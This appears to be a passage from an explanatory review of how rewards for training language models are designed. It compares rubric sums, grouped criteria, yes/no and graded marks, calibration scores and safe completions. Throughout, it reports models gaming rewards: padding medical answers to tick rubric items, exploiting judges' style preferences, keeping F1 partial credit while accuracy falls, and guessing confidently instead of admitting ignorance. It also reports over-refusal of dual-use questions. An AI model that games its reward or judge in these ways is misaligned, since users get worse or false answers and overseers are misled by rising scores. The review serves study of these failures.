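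| Quality, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more, but they were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics caused this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than every way it could be wrong, irrelevant or long-winded.

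The model also doesn't see the rubric while answering, so it can gain reward by mentioning anything that might be on it. When shown the medical rubrics, the untrained model earned 75% of the available reward from the panel. In the weak-judge run, where the model didn't see the rubrics, it never got above 38% during training.

The panel preferred shorter answers partly because its instructions were to mark down padding and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. The damage also varied with the questions, and on HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup once and describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. They suggest testing the cause by changing the weights or adding criteria about what to avoid.

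### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the marks. In its experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the ordinary score on each conversation's criteria. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person.

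Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion requires that a wordy answer not distract the user from seeking emergency care.

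DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. A judge from the same family as the training judge found that appropriateness fell by only 8 points instead of 28, so it may have shared some of the training judge's weaknesses. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of medical pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%.

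Weighted sums did not do this much damage in every subject. The researchers also trained models for other subjects and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether an answer avoids repetition and unhelpful material. This score fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

Part of the problem was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much the reward changed, in points out of 100. In the last column of the table, criteria are grouped, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

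| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

With a weighted sum, an answer could drop its key advice, name one extra item and still gain about six points overall. Grouping removed the reward for naming items but didn't increase the penalty for missing advice, possibly because many answers before training already failed the groups that contained the advice.

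Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, more than naming items did. It also made answers more likely to fail a separate check for redundancy.

### Changing only how the marks combine

The researchers then trained new models on the same questions, changing one part of the reward at a time. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

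| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups where all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark from 1 to 10 for the whole answer | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, pass or fail | 36.8 | 35.0 |
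| Rewritten groups, four levels | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group of four equally weighted criteria is rewarded only when an answer meets all four, and the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first three. Meeting the fourth completes the group only one time in eight, so on average it adds half as much reward as it would in a weighted sum. If the first three are each 90% likely, it adds 2.9 times as much as in a weighted sum. The model therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete group than by meeting easy criteria across many groups.

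To make the rewritten groups, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, turned each group into a paragraph, and added a condition that makes the whole group fail. For example, one rubric for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident went from 32 criteria to four groups. The group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

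Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness while keeping yes/no marks. Scoring each group on four levels did no better than scoring it pass or fail. In this experiment, the loss seems to have come from summing the criteria rather than from the lack of grades. But the researchers didn't try graded marks for each original criterion in an ordinary weighted sum, so whether grades would help there remains unknown.

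Length alone can't explain the difference between the rewards. Training with the rewritten groups led to answers of about 9,800 characters, which were more appropriate than the 6,800-character answers from the shortened weighted-sum version. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this comparison doesn't show how well a weighted sum would work with brief answers.

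*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides evidence that rubrics leave out important things. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which checked whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with a weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups. Both the missing criteria and the way of combining marks therefore seem to matter. These gains may overstate the benefit, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

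None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still sums across groups, so a model can gain by adding material for another group. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so better wording may have mattered more than grouping there.

The researchers got a much better result by training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about as good as with the rewritten groups. A rubric may therefore be safer for choosing among finished answers than for rewarding a model over hundreds of training steps.

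### Changes that yes/no marks can't show

Even if graded marks don't improve the reward, they may help people monitor training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each yes/no mark as a latent score compared with one cutoff. Call the score S and the cutoff τ, and suppose that training changes every score to

S′ = τ + d(S − τ), where d is greater than 0.

Multiplying each score's distance from the cutoff by a positive number d moves the scores away from the cutoff if d is above 1 and towards it if d is below 1. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes. With a cutoff of 60 and a d of 2, a score of 45 falls to 30 and still fails, while a score of 65 rises to 70 and still passes.

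The stretch doesn't show up in the pass rate either. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, 69% of answers pass. The stretch raises the average to 70 and the standard deviation to 20, but 69% still pass. Adding a "partly met" grade for scores between 40 and 60 would make the stretch visible, because the share of answers below 40 rises from 0.6% to 6.7%.

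A second cutoff works because the stretch moves every point on the scale except 60. It leaves a cutoff at 40 in place only if d is 1, which means no stretch. Cole proves that if the scores on all criteria follow a joint bell curve before and after training, separate stretches of this kind are the only changes that cannot be detected from yes/no marks, even by examining the full pattern of marks across criteria. With three grades and fixed cutoffs, every such change can be detected.

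Cole illustrated the result with a judge's marks on seven criteria for answers to maths problems and college science problems. After fitting the model to these marks, Cole stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases, the distribution of yes/no marks stayed the same, as the theorem requires, while the three-grade distribution changed. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect the change in the three-grade distribution at least 96.5% of the time in each case, but this is a best case in which the monitor knows the exact distributions before and after the stretch.

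No scale, however fine, can detect every harmful change. Suppose a more confident tone raises the judge's opinion of an answer on every criterion, especially those that best reflect overall quality. The marks will look the same as if the answers had improved. Cole constructed two models with identical marks on a three-grade scale but predicted accuracy that differed by 18 percentage points. Developers would need outside evidence, such as known correct answers, to tell the two models apart.

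Cole built these hidden changes by hand. Four searches through answers from training runs found no natural example of a harmful change that left the marks exactly the same. On HealthBench, the model of how scores move during training predicted the marks less accurately than assuming no change. The theory is therefore least well supported for medical answers, where the weighted sum did the most damage.

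A yes/no reward also gives a model no incentive to stretch its scores, because stretching them changes no marks and so earns no reward. The model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did earn more marks, and a judge with different criteria could see the problem without a third grade. Cole gives a good reason to keep grades when the judge already provides them, but little evidence that adding them would stop the kind of reward hacking seen so far.

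### Leaving out part of the rubric

Shan and Shao interpret rubric exploitation as overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to one particular list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Rubric Dropout* by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They compute the reward for every answer to the same question from the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between answers stays fair.

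A model can meet some criteria by habit. For example, opening every answer with a tidy bulleted list may earn it a mark for good organisation, whatever the list contains. Other criteria are oddly specific, such as one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" in an answer about the age at which children get a common elbow injury. That rubric comes from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection that also supplied the medical rubrics for Mahmoud and colleagues and for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the three studies may share some of its weaknesses.

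Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard and from ResearchQA, a test about research topics. The table shows these scores.

| | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
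| Medicine, about 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, about 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about 30% left out | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science, about 50% left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score, and it slowed the decline afterwards but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with half the rubric left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria gave an average of 27.7, slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

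The method doesn't address the trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. Each criterion keeps the same relative value on average over many steps, so easy points can still make up for a missing decision. The method does change how reliably a habit that satisfies one criterion earns a reward.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if dropout removes only one of a pair, the other still rewards the same habit. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and they report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and two subjects. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the only case with two runs of each method, and the two pairs of runs disagree. Dropping similar criteria together scored 25.1 and then 25.9, while dropping criteria separately scored 26.2 and then 23.1. The reported 2.8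 compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, dropping criteria separately scored higher. Most of the other results rest on single runs, so differences of a point or two could be luck.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the full-rubric model's best score was 67.5, ten points above the late-training average of the model trained with half the criteria left out. The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising, and the stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per unit of text.

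Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible warning signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the point where the reference panel's score peaked.

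## All-or-nothing rewards compared with graded rewards

A rubric with many yes/no criteria still produces a graded reward, but developers who train models to reason through problems usually use a single verdict. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning works this way. A single verdict is a natural choice for a sum with one right answer. When answers vary in quality, or the model is unsure, where the cutoff is set affects what the model learns to do.

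### What raises a pass rate

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and an answer passes if its quality is above a cutoff c. The average reward is then the pass rate,

P(pass) = Φ((μ − c) / σ),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x. The table shows how much the pass rate rises when the average improves by 0.1 and σ is 1.

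| Average quality, relative to the cutoff | Pass rate | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 2.5 |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 4.0 |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 2.3 |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 0.5 |

The same improvement raises the expected reward nearly 80 times as much at the cutoff as three units below it. If the reward were the quality score, the improvement would raise it by 0.1 everywhere. Training on verdicts therefore favours prompts on which the model is close to passing, much as a pass mark draws teachers' attention to borderline pupils.

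A model can also raise its pass rate without improving its average answer. If the average is one unit below the cutoff, doubling the standard deviation σ from 1 to 2 raises the pass rate from 16% to 31%. But if the average is one unit above the cutoff, the same doubling lowers the pass rate from 84% to 69%. A reward equal to the quality score would stay the same on average in both cases.

So a model that usually falls short gains by taking risks, such as giving a bold answer instead of a cautious one. Taking risks is useful when a program can check every attempt and discard the failures, because one good proof in a hundred attempts is enough, but it is harmful when a patient gets only one answer. In the example with an average one unit below the cutoff, doubling σ also raises the share of very bad answers (more than three units below the cutoff) from 2% to 16%.

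### When a whole group fails

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If one answer in eight passes, that answer gets about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

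If each of n independent answers passes with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same verdict is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition maths. The reward was exactly zero on about 70% of steps, and Verma drafted an order to stop the run because it looked broken. But the reward averaged 0.48 on the other steps, and the model was learning from them. In another run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard. Verma recommends tracking the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward, since the average reward doesn't show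 whether the model still has anything to learn from.

One remedy, called dynamic sampling, is to discard these groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. At a pass rate of 5%, the model must generate about three groups of eight for every one it can use. Another remedy is to give partial credit, so that a near miss scores higher than nonsense and the model can still learn from a group of failures.

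*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) analyses a simpler training method without a group average, in which only right answers change the model. In their calculation, the standard deviation of the update from one answer is √((1 − p)/p) times its average, where p is the pass rate. This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 4.4 when p is 5%, so progress on hard prompts is much noisier. They also prove that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no update. Graded rewards would have the same problem, because identical answers would get identical grades.

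Li and Ng propose grading the reasoning as well as the final answer. A language model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a source and scores it 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. They add the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer, so two wrong answers can earn different rewards if one has sounder reasoning. In their experiments, this reduced false statements and improved results in maths.

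Partial credit is most tempting for long tasks, where complete success is rare. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to draw specific scientific conclusions from raw data about tissues and tumours. Only 5.9% of 792 runs reached the right conclusion. When language models graded the intermediate steps against a rubric, 94.2% of the fully graded runs earned some credit.

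The rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with passing, but so few runs passed that the correlation could hardly exceed 0.5 if the scores followed a bell curve. Among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, 34% passed. The scores therefore help predict success, but most runs with excellent scores still reached the wrong conclusion. Diks and colleagues use the scores to diagnose failures and keep pass or fail as the official result.

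### Why right/wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each answers 60 correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, the model that abstains scores 60 and the one that guesses averages 64, despite giving about 36 wrong answers.

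Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that all-or-nothing grading is a major reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, a judge marks answers from 1 to 10, but the researchers suspect that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

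Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a t of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and for 90% it is 9. With a penalty of 3, the honest model in the example still scores 60, but the guesser falls to −44. This is the same rule that sets a doctor's cutoff for treatment, with the penalty measuring how much worse a wrong answer is than a missed right one.

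Some exams for people have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the confidence level, t, in each question. A model can then take more risks when t is low and fewer when it is high, which it has no way to do if the penalty is hidden. They also want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate honesty tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

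The argument proves that guessing raises a score, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Their marking scheme treats all mistakes equally, so a date that is one day off gets the same score as one that is a century off.

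### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues keep the right/wrong verdict but make the model state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = s − (q − s)²,

where s is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to assess predictions. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

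If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports a probability q equal to p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

Some scores that encourage honesty can still reward a model more for failing on purpose than for trying. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalties. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

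Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
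|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier score reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than before, while the Brier score reward roughly halved the original error. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

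A gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers. But an accurate confidence figure lets users choose their own cutoff. A doctor might ignore any answer below 95%, while someone doing a pub quiz would use one at 30%.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge without penalising models for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates are about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini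 4 Argon at high effort. A strong model therefore doesn't have to guess often, though these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the rewards used in training.

A model with a high rate can also give few wrong answers, because the more questions it gets right, the fewer it has left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

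The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights factual accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5% in its overall ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues wanted this kind of change, though most of the ranking still depends on other tests.

### An all-or-nothing reward that reduced false claims

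In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that yes/no rewards discouraged falsehoods more than graded ones did, contrary to what the evidence so far might suggest. They trained models on ordinary questions from chatbot users. For each answer, a program retrieved relevant web pages and a language model checked whether anything in the answer contradicted them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found even one.

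The researchers compared the all-or-nothing reward with two graded rewards. The first, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and calculates the share that the web pages support. The second is a judge's overall quality score from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares the quality of chatbot answers.

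| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| No contradiction, 1 or 0 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The yes/no reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39% and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score. The graded VeriScore reward cut false claims almost as much, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. The pattern was similar in a 4-billion-parameter model, where the yes/no reward reduced the rate of false claims from 66.2% to 37.7% and VeriScore reduced it to 46.9%.

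After training, the model mostly left out what it would have got wrong. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 40%, up from 22% before training. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

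Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so the rule itself helped to preserve the skills those tests measure. The paper doesn't explain how the rule applied to the VeriScore model, whose AlpacaEval score fell by more than 20%.

### Why the graded reward did worse

VeriScore measures the share of claims that are true, so a model can raise its score by adding easy ones. Suppose an answer has six true claims and four false ones, for a score of 0.6. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.8, although the four errors remain. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague, high-level statements. Under the no-contradiction rule, the answer scores 0 with or without the additions, because true claims can't offset an error.

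Chen and colleagues also tested three other rewards to see which part of their method mattered:

- **VeriScore with a cutoff at 0.5:** this turned the graded score into a yes or no, but the reward still depended on writing style and general quality still suffered.
- **The share of claims that nothing contradicts:** the model learned to write true statements that were less relevant to the question.
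- **A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same checking model:** the trained model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles.

The first result shows that binarization alone didn't cause the success. With a cutoff at 0.5, an answer can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported, and padding can still raise its score above the cutoff. The third result comes closest to directly comparing grades with verdicts, because it kept the same checker. It suggests that this checker was better at spotting a contradiction than at deciding whether an answer deserved a 6 or a 7.

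The no-contradiction rule favours answers that make fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. An answer with no claims always passes. Like most developers, Chen and colleagues penalised differences from the original model. At a strength of 0.001, this penalty was too weak for one model, which wrote very short, uninformative answers until they raised it to 0.003. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 without this problem, so the right strength seems to vary from model to model.

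"I don't know" also contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. Chen and colleagues' verdict differs from ordinary right/wrong marking mainly in this way, and the difference reverses the incentive to guess.

| Marking | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right/wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
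| No contradiction | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never pays more |

With this reward alone, a model would do best to decline every question it had any doubt about. The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it answering. Whether a yes/no reward encourages guessing therefore depends on whether "I don't know" falls above or below the cutoff.

### Partial credit that rises while accuracy falls

Verma describes a similar failure in a model trained to search for answers. The reward was F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Lake Victoria", "Lake Tanganyika" matches one word of two and earns 0.5. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of answers that matched exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of that fall could come from correct answers that were worded differently, such as "Victoria", but Verma treats it as reward hacking.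 The eventual solution was to make the reward depend on whether the answer was correct.

How easily a model can game partial credit depends on what earns it. When a model has to draw a box around an object in a picture, overlap with the correct box is almost exactly what the developer wants, so a higher score nearly always means a better box. Word overlap with a reference answer is a much looser guide to whether an answer is correct. Marks for intermediate steps in a proof are safe from gaming only if something can reliably check each step.

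A model that fails nearly every time learns very little from yes/no verdicts, so even imperfect partial credit may be worth using, despite the risk that the model will exploit it. Once the model succeeds fairly often, verdicts provide plenty of information. Partial credit then adds less, and the model can still exploit it. No experiment described here tested switching from one to the other during training.

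### From refusing to safe completions

Developers have often made safety training a yes/no decision too, teaching models to comply with requests that seemed safe and refuse those that seemed dangerous. This works badly for questions with both innocent and harmful uses. Someone who asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas may be trying to prevent an accident or to hurt someone. Full compliance could help a person do harm, but a refusal withholds safety information from people who need it.

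OpenAI introduced an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Training now assesses the safety of the model's answer instead of the apparent intention behind the request. The reward penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how severe the harm could be. Helpful answers also earn reward, whether they address the request directly or suggest something safer. For the question about cleaning products, the model could list what not to mix and explain what to do after breathing in fumes, without describing how to produce more gas.

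If every unsafe answer gets the same penalty, an answer with one risky detail gets the same reward as a complete set of harmful instructions. A penalty that grows with severity favors less harmful answers, even among unsafe ones.

OpenAI tested safe completions in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which was trained with the method, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The method made answers to dual-use requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and substantially increased helpfulness. Human and automated raters consistently preferred the answers it produced. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the change in training caused these improvements.

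*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for making refusals more useful while keeping a firm line between complying and refusing. It steers the model to explain a refusal and offer constructive alternatives. The person asking about toxic gas might then get safe cleaning advice, but someone whose innocent question falls on the refusal side of the line still wouldn't get an answer to it.
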